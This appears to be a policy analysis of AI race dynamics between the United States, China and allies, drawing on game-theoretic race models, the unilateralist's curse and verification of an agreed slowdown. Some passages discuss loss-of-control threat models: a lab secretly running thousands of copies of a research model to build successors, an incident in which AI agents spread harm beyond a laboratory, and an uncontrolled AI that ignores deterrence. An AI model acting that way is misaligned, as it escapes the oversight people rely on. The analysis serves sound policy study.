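This check is limited because buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its customers' records, but it has much less reason to reject a cheap and useful model because the developer was careless about a small risk of global catastrophe. The follower's model may also be the less safe one, as CAISI's jailbreaking test of DeepSeek suggested. Customers who switched to it would then be punishing the leader for its prices or its caution instead of its recklessness.

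American buyers already have several leading American companies to choose from, so a Chinese model adds less to their bargaining power than it would if one company had a monopoly. Washington could also restrict Chinese models. A Chinese follower could restrain American companies through the market only if its model were good enough, legal to use and safer in a way buyers could verify. Kimi K3 came close on general ability, but nobody has shown that it made an American company more careful.

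### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Suppose a leading developer has trained a model that can do AI research, and it wants to put thousands of copies to work before finishing safety tests. It won't sell or announce the model. Critics of a fast race fear this use most, because the model could help build a more dangerous successor before outsiders knew that either existed.

If a model isn't for sale, customers can't refuse it, and a follower's experts can't test it unless the leader gives them access or spies copy it. If spies learn that the model is dangerous, their government may hesitate to say so publicly, since the leader might then discover how it found out.

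A saboteur has the same problem. An unsigned reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article says that fully automated research would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. Detection is possible if the leader moves thousands of chips to research or stops selling some of its services. But the same data centre can serve customers one day and run research the next. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the Gulf sites it struck did military work, and says armed forces can't reliably tell from outside what runs on large commercial clouds.

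Whether the threat works then depends on how much time the follower has. A follower that needs four months to detect the project, confirm what it is and prepare an attack can stop a process that takes six months, but not one that takes three weeks. Even during the slower process, the model would have months in which to cause an accident.

A smaller prize could still help, because it changes the leader's incentives whether or not anyone is watching. But automated research could also turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, so the prize may look largest there.

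The Hugging Face incident, which began inside OpenAI, offers partial evidence. Neither OpenAI's customers nor a Chinese follower about six months behind prevented it. The incident shows that harm can spread beyond a laboratory before outsiders have a chance to object. It doesn't prove that a rival could never restrain a laboratory, because the damage was small and the agents weren't building their own successors.

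Evaluators with employee-level access could object in time to stop a reckless deployment if they saw the model before the company started using it and someone had the power to act on their warning. The leading developer can give them that access whether its nearest foreign rival is a month or five years behind.

### Abuse of power and accidents

A leader that means to use AI to dominate other countries knows what it is planning, so it can weigh the chance that they will resist. A capable follower is most useful as a counterweight in this case, because it can match some of the leader's weapons, protect itself and perhaps shelter its allies.

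A capable follower does much less to protect the leading country's own citizens. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A strong China might limit what such a ruler did abroad, but it couldn't do much to protect American courts or elections. The ruler might even cite the Chinese threat to justify emergency powers.

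Accidents are harder for a follower to prevent, because a leader that believes its model is safe doesn't think a threat against reckless deployment applies to it. The threat could still help if it covered a whole practice, such as fully automated research, even if the leader thought it was safe. It might also persuade the leader to run more tests. But if the leader responded with secrecy, fewer people would be looking for the flaw it had missed.

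The follower also cannot rely on deterring the AI itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a capable AI outside human control may not respond to sanctions, legal liability or the threat of force. These measures work on a government because it has something to lose and can change its behavior.

Sharing safety research suits this problem better than threats do. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of superintelligence, so even bitter rivals have reason to share ways of aligning it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A follower with good researchers could similarly warn the leader about a flaw it had found. The leader wouldn't have to trust the warning, because it could look for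 the same flaw in its own models.

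## Does it matter how many followers there are, and whose they are?

Only the follower that would catch up first limits how long a leader can pause, so a national developer in third place or lower usually doesn't affect the leader's room to pause. More developers can still make a race more dangerous, because a newcomer might turn out to be a close second, and any developer able to build a dangerous model might deploy it recklessly. An ally restricts the leader less than an equally close rival does, provided the ally doesn't much mind coming second.

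### The follower that sets the limit

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China and eighteen months ahead of France, and both followers move at their normal speed. The Americans can pause for six months before China catches up. If France cuts its lag to nine months, that limit stays the same, because China still catches up first. France shortens the possible pause only if its lag falls below six months.

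Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that even in a race with no finish line, a company has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is of its nearest rival.

How long a leader can pause depends on how fast its followers are moving as well as how far behind they are. If export controls halved China's speed, China would need twelve months instead of six to catch an American leader that had stopped. A French developer nine months behind would catch up first, so the American leader could pause for nine months. The same would be true if China joined the pause. A developer in third place could also help the one in second, for instance by publishing its research or model weights.

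### More entrants and smaller leads

Suppose each of n teams has a capability drawn independently and uniformly at random from a range of length 1. These capabilities divide the range into n + 1 stretches, counting the one at each end, all with the same average length. The expected gap between the top two teams is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is one third for two teams and one sixth for five. The chance that the leader is at least 0.3 ahead falls from 49% with two teams to 17% with five.

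In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend only on the gap to second place. Extra teams add risk because one of them might be a close second, but a team that turns out to be weak doesn't affect the leader's precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams and with five, calculated from the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.6. As before, a higher μ means that capability matters more and corner-cutting matters less.

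| Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% → 67% | 58% → 75% | 48% → 72% |
| 2 | 0% → 33% | 21% → 51% | 27% → 51% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 3% → 2% | 12% → 26% |

Adding teams lowers the risk only if each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ is above about 4.5, because only weak teams cut corners under these conditions and a weak team seldom beats four others. Real developers can test most of one another's released models, so the last column fits them better. In that column, extra teams always add risk.

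The model also gives every new team the same chance of leading, which is unrealistic for a new national developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, so a new European developer would probably start well behind. The model fits better when China gains another well-funded laboratory, since each one gives China another chance of being a close second.

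### Do newcomers divide resources or add to them?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share of the total into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

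As an invented example, one firm with 100 units of compute might use 40 for safety. Four firms with 25 units each might use only 5 each for safety, or 20 in total, and they might use some of that to repeat one another's experiments.

The paper also finds that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

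Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than this critical number and raises it when there are more. Limiting every firm's compute could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous.

A new national developer usually brings its own money and chips instead of taking a share of the leader's. Gan models this case with equally capable laboratories that each have their own compute. With two laboratories, each puts 11% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each puts in 50%, and the chance is 75%. With four or five, each puts in 95%, the model's maximum, and the chance is 81%.

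In Gan's model, laboratories race faster as their number grows, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so all the extra risk comes from faster racing. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, the pressure to race peaks at three laboratories, but the total risk keeps rising up to five, the largest number calculated.

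In both models, more competitors mean more risk, whether or not the newcomers bring their own resources. In practice, newcomers fall between these two cases, because a government can pay for a new laboratory but the world can't quickly produce more advanced chips or experienced researchers.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that having two competitors can be worse than having more or fewer. In the model, each player chooses how powerful a version of a technology to build. More power improves a player's chance of winning, but any version above an unknown threshold destroys everyone. With many players, a slightly more powerful version is less likely to beat all the others, so each player has less reason to build one.

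The size of the effect depends on the details. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe is worth ten times as much as winning, and a version that is 10% more powerful multiplies a player's odds of beating a rival by 17. With two players, the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is 42%. Polborn's formula gives 32% for five players, but it rules out only gains from small increases in power. Polborn's full definition of a stable outcome also rules out gains from large increases, which raises the chance with five players to about 38%.

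Even that modest improvement assumes that the newcomers are no keener to win than the original two. In this model, who joins the race matters more than how many do, because the keenest player sets the level of risk for everyone. Once one player has taken a greater risk, the others gain nothing by holding back. Adding a third player who values winning twice as much as the first two raises the chance of catastrophe from 42% to 56%.

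### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that never overtakes anyone can still cause a disaster. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. The most optimistic actor then decides for all of them, so harmful steps happen too often, even if every actor wants what is best for everyone and makes only random errors.

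If p is the chance that one actor wrongly goes ahead, and the actors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n actors does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each capable developer has a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous model recklessly. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two developers and 34% with eight.

One of the paper's examples comes from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. Other scientists may have realised this too and kept quiet. After war broke out, Rotblat thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

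Bostrom and colleagues recommend more caution as the number of actors grows. In one of their calculations, each actor's estimate of a step's value has a typical error of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four. But racing developers tend to become less cautious when a new rival appears.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for AI. Developers train models on similar data with similar methods, and some Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, so they may make the same mistakes. If eight developers always made the same judgment, the chance of a reckless deployment would stay at 5%. If half of each developer's 5% risk came from a shared mistake, the chance would be about 21%. Polborn's model is an extreme case, in which every player faces the same threshold and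 only the most powerful version matters.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more similar. They also find that some firms hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

Developers also react to one another, which can raise or lower the risk. If competition among eight developers raised each one's chance of recklessness from 5% to 8%, the chance that at least one was reckless would rise from 34% to 49%. An accident at one company could instead make the others more careful. A developer that reaches a dangerous level two years after the first may also find that others have already built defences. The 34% figure is therefore only an illustration, but increasing the number of capable developers should increase the risk unless they nearly always make the same mistakes or make one another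 more careful.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought institutions often prevent the problem. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because years of trials follow. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. Governments have since begun to test AI models, but nothing comparable to drug approval would stop most developers from deploying a model recklessly.

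### Is an allied follower better than a rival one?

How hostile a follower is can matter as much as how far behind it is. In Armstrong's two-team model, a leader can spend up to L/e months on safety, where L is its lead and e is the follower's enmity. With several followers, the limit is the lowest L/e among them.

| Follower | Lag | Enmity | Time the leader can spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
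| Rival state | 6 months | 0.6 | 10 months |
| Friendly ally | 2 months | 0.2 | 10 months |
| Ally that badly wants to win | 2 months | 0.6 | 3.3 months |

An ally two months behind may therefore restrict the leader no more than a rival six months behind. But an alliance between governments doesn't guarantee low enmity between their companies. OpenAI and Anthropic put pressure on each other even though they are in the same country, and a British or French company that competed for their customers might do the same.

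Allies do have advantages when it comes to cooperation. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety:

- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
- A developer gains little by taking advantage of others' restraint.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Allies usually trust each other more than rivals do, and a leader that slows down has less to lose if an ally keeps going than if a rival does. The United States would lose some sales if Britain pulled ahead, but it wouldn't fear a British attack. The last condition doesn't favour allies over rivals, since an AI catastrophe could hurt both just as badly.

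Allies can also check one another's work more easily. American and British government testers have already evaluated a Chinese model together, so they could use the same tests and standards on models from each other's countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) notes that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information.

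Sharing research with allies gives rivals more chances to steal it. Suppose the United States gives an ally its latest research, and Chinese spies steal it from the ally. If the theft saves China two months of work, the United States' room to pause falls from six months to four, even though the ally never overtook anyone. Forethought also warns that security gets harder as more countries join a project.

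An ally could also refuse to slow down. American law wouldn't bind a developer based entirely in Europe, and customers and researchers might move to that developer if American companies paused. The developer's government might welcome that, or might use its position to bargain. Forethought lists threats that allies could make to win a share in an American AGI project, including withholding chipmaking equipment, racing faster with fewer precautions, and selling model weights to China. No ally has made these threats over AGI, and Forethought admits many seem unlikely today, but it expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close.

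### Should middle powers build one model together?

Few countries other than the United States and China could afford to fund a frontier developer alone. Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, want a group of these other countries to share chips, data and researchers in one project, citing Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

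Even together, these countries would start far behind. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI compute equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips. China had the equivalent of 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. A project with a third of China's compute would probably come third and not change how much room the United States has to pause.

The project could grow quickly, since Europe plans five large computing centres by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. Researchers may be harder to get. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but some have already moved to American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to return.

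Abecassis and colleagues mainly worry that countries without their own frontier models will become dependent on foreign ones or fall behind. On racing, they argue that the project needn't lead the field to be useful and wouldn't have to chase short-term profits. They hope it would start a "race-to-the-top", in which developers become more responsible in order to attract scarce researchers. But they also want it to reach and perhaps pass the frontier, and they urge governments to act quickly. If it succeeded, the leader would have another close follower. They don't estimate whether better behaviour would make up for that.

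In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a cautious public project can make the race safer in some conditions. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that private competitors may become more careful in response. Gan's model is less encouraging. When one laboratory slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the commercial prize is large but speed up if it is small. A project far behind the frontier might have no effect on rivals.

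Forethought's plan would bring the United States into the project. Nine founding countries would fund it, and members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, if technically possible, to guard against a takeover by one member.

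The project aims to get far enough ahead to slow down at critical moments. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The project would first train models with perhaps three to ten times as much compute as companies would otherwise use, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this earlier arrival in exchange for more control, but warns that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

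Both plans would combine several national efforts, but they could have opposite effects on the lead. Allies that join the leader add to its resources and stop competing with it, while allies that join one another could turn several distant followers into one close follower. Suppose a European project got within four months of the United States while China stayed six months behind. The United States could then pause for only four months instead of six if Europe continued development, although by the L/e rule a friendly Europe would have little reason to overtake it.

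Other countries can also choose not to compete at the frontier. Chatham House describes a strategy of committing to either the American or the Chinese AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that such dependence would expose a country's economy and politics to decisions made elsewhere, but also advises middle powers not to attempt complete self-sufficiency. Neither choice would add a developer to the race. Countries such as the Netherlands and Japan would still have some influence over the leader because it needs their chipmaking equipment.

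## Does a capable follower make an agreed slowdown more likely?

A close follower gives a leader a good reason to negotiate, because the leader can't slow down for long on its own. But it makes an agreement harder to keep, because each side has less time to respond if the other cheats. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

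### What each country would gain

In Gan's model, the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower pauses for the same 12 months, the chance is 27%. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the chance to 7%, and one of 36 months cuts it to about 2%. These figures assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

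A leader with a longer lead could get more of this benefit alone, so it has less need of a deal.

The follower has more reason than the leader to object to an agreed slowdown. If both countries stop where they are, the follower stays behind until the pause ends. If both slow to half speed, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level. A country a few weeks behind might accept that, but one years behind would be agreeing to remain much weaker and would probably see the deal as a way to keep it weaker.

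Negotiators could instead set a ceiling on capability and let the follower catch up to it. That would be fairer, but the leader would give up its lead, and with it some of its protection against cheating.

Every additional capable state is another party to inspect and another that might cheat. If each state inspects all the others, two states need two sets of inspections and five states need twenty. A shared inspectorate would need only five, but every state would have to trust it. Agreements among many states can still work, since nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, as the United States and China would.

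### Why a close follower is harder to hold to a deal

Gan models an agreement in which each country can keep to a pause or secretly resume development. Both pay for monitoring, and more monitoring raises the chance of catching a cheat in time to respond. The agreement can hold only under two conditions:

1. The countries buy enough monitoring to make cheating a bad gamble.
2. The monitoring costs each country no more than it gains from the agreement.

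The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the gain. In the main example, this happens when the response time falls below 6.9 months. Because compute keeps growing, the follower's catch-up time shrinks from 12 months to 6.9 months after about 19 months. The table shows how other assumptions change the result for a planned 36-month pause.

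| Change to the main example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 19 months |
| 61% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, instead of 81% | 8 months |
| That share is 41% | 2.5 months |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and makes all its own discoveries | It can't start |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | 11 months |
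| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause | 25.5 months |

The follower is six months behind in every row, so it is the follower's ability to advance without the leader's help that shortens the agreement. A follower that has already caught up is even harder to hold to an agreement, because any secret progress puts it ahead. When the two are level, the agreement can't start if a six-month lead would be decisive, and it lasts about 12 months if only a 12-month lead would be.

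In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a close follower makes a mutual pause easier to keep, because it has a good chance of winning without cheating. Gan's model shows a similar effect. If the follower expects 55% of strategic control instead of 50%, the agreement holds for nearly 26 months instead of 19. A stronger follower is therefore less tempted to cheat but quicker if it does, and neither model shows which matters more for the United States and China.

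### What governments have agreed

No agreement so far limits how fast anyone develops AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is about safety checks inside American companies. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general.) It asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
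- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is one page long and has no penalties, though its text leaves room to turn these steps into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

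Better safety checks could still reduce risk. In Gan's model of commercial racing, if the accord led all three laboratories to raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would offset some of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. With the same safety effort and a common limit on capability research, the chance would be 4%.

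The two governments reached their own agreement during President Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely. The agreement set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese text.

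Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The US and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). These measures could stop an AI accident from turning into a military crisis. The incident channel might also give each government better evidence of the danger, though the published wording doesn't oblige either to report anything.

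Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a rule would restrict how armies use AI, but not how fast companies could improve their models.

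Washington does try to slow AI development through its chip controls, but only in China.

### How China sees the calls to slow down

Many Chinese commentators think that American companies want a slowdown to protect their lead. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents this case at length. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and tests more easily than newcomers could.

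The newspaper's best evidence was the companies' behaviour. When Amodei called for restraint, Anthropic was raising money and buying huge amounts of compute, and it had not slowed its own work. In the same essay, Amodei also asked for continued chip controls. Some of the suspicion also comes from outside China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules in their own favour.

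Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run by at least six weeks weakens the charge of hypocrisy a little, and a company that gains from a slowdown can still be right about the danger. But the prospects of an agreement depend less on whether the suspicion is fair than on whether Chinese leaders share it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's essay by warning against confrontation and "vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development.

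Openness is China's main alternative to an American-led slowdown. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that China has been catching up while setting up its own body for AI governance and backing open-source models. Gan's commercial model offers some theoretical support for openness. If every laboratory in the model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. But real developers publish late and keep some research secret. This partial openness helps followers catch up without removing the reward for being first.

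Some prominent Chinese figures have supported limits on AI. In March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang joined Western researchers in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks. Their statement proposed several red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Amodei's speed limit has the similar aim of stopping models from building their successors without human involvement. The two sides might therefore find it easier to agree to restrict this practice than to agree on a general pace.

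Chinese officials have been less specific. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in January 2025 about disorderly competition in AI. Xi said during his Washington visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Days later, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the new dialogue, as Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. A government could say all of this whether it was preparing to negotiate a slowdown or had no intention of accepting one.

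### Whether to pause before negotiating

Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first and to keep their chip controls while they seek an agreement with China. On this view, a country that gives up its lead early has less to bargain with. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland writes that if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

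The two sides disagree partly about how much a domestic slowdown can achieve. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that such a slowdown could make the risk very small without much help from China. If so, an agreement would be useful but could wait. But Lifland thinks safety needs many years, in which case the United States has to reach an agreement anyway, and waiting only uses up time.

They also disagree about what would persuade China. The complaints in Global Times give the AI Futures Project some support, because a pause would answer the charge that American companies call for restraint without practising it. A pause is a convincing signal because it requires a sacrifice. But China might use the time to catch up, and arms control talks can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union needed two and a half years to conclude their first strategic arms agreements, in 1972. An American pause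 of that length would last five times as long as China would need to close a six-month lead at its present speed.

Gan's illustrative payoffs give a rough idea of how likely a deal must be for pausing first to be worthwhile. At the start of a pause, an agreement is worth 1.64 to each country after monitoring costs. A race is worth 1, and pausing throughout while the other country races is worth 0.6. If there is no chance of a deal without a prior pause, pausing first is worthwhile when it creates at least a 39% chance. If there is already a 20% chance without one, pausing first has to raise it to at least 51%. A leader that is ready to resume loses less when talks fail. If being ready halves the loss, the thresholds fall to 24% and 39%.

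A short pause with a fixed end date would limit the loss further. The United States could pause for two months and offer to extend the pause only if China paused too. This would use up a third of a six-month lead, but it would show much more commitment than publishing an essay would.

### Do export controls make an agreement harder?

Chip controls slow the follower, which gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. By Gan's formulas, the agreement in the main example can hold for about 24 months instead of 19 if the follower's own research is a quarter slower.

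But controls can also make the follower more inclined to cheat. The main example assumes that the two countries will share strategic control equally unless one of them cheats successfully. If the controls shift the expected split to 55–45 in the leader's favour, the follower gets less from complying and has more to gain from cheating. The agreement then holds for only about 16 months, less than it would without controls. A shift of about three percentage points is enough to cancel the benefit of the controls.

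These figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and the model leaves out resentment and mistrust, which probably increase the harm. Chinese analysts already cite the controls as proof that American talk of safety is about dominance, and they can cite each new restriction the same way.

The United States could also offer to relax its controls in return for limits on Chinese development, but this would work only if China believed the offer. Amodei's argument makes the offer harder to believe, because he wants the controls partly to keep an authoritarian government from gaining military superiority, and an agreement on AI safety wouldn't remove that concern.

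In the longer term, export controls may make inspection harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated so that governments can track AI hardware. If China can't buy American chips, it has more reason to build its own supply chain, which foreigners would find harder to monitor.

The controls have not stopped the two countries from talking. The rule on rented computing power took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. But China gives up very little by attending a dialogue, so its willingness to attend is poor evidence that it would accept limits while the controls remain. The controls most likely make a limit on Chinese development harder to negotiate, unless the United States offers to relax them as part of the deal.

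### What inspectors would have to check

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, outlines how a verified pause could work. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause:

- Each country declares its compute.
- Inspectors count chips and audit data centres.
- Companies train models only in audited data centres.
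- Both countries make their research transparent.

An agreed slowdown would require many new mechanisms, and a five-year pause is about three times as long as Gan's main example can support. Cheaper monitoring and joint safety research would both help.

Large data centres are the easiest part to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites only one analysis as evidence that outsiders can detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a country might hide smaller sites. Ten thousand H100s would be about 4% of the compute China had in October 2025. By the square-root rule, a secret project of that size could work at about a fifth of China's full research speed. It would need about 29 months to make the progress China would normally make in six months, or less if it could copy the leader's models or add more chips.

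Inspectors would also face the same problems as spies and saboteurs. Declared chips can be switched from serving customers to research, and a better algorithm may need few chips. Hidden models would weaken each side's trust, but checking for them requires access to company laboratories, where a rival's inspectors might learn valuable secrets. Gan's monitoring costs don't include the risk of exposing those secrets.

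Detecting a violation is only useful if there is time to respond. A 1989 US assessment of how to verify nuclear arms limits treated timely detection as one of three tasks, along with collecting information and judging whether a violation matters. *How to Catch a GPU* mainly covers collecting information. It does not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or how either should respond to a violation.

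Imperfect monitoring can discourage cheating. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough at the start of the pause. But a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most they would be willing to buy. A government that worries about a reckless or overconfident rival may therefore reject an agreement that would deter a rational rival.

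Governments could start by exchanging information, which would be easier because neither side would have to slow down. *The Closing Window* proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. The dialogue the two countries set up in September would be an obvious place to arrange this.
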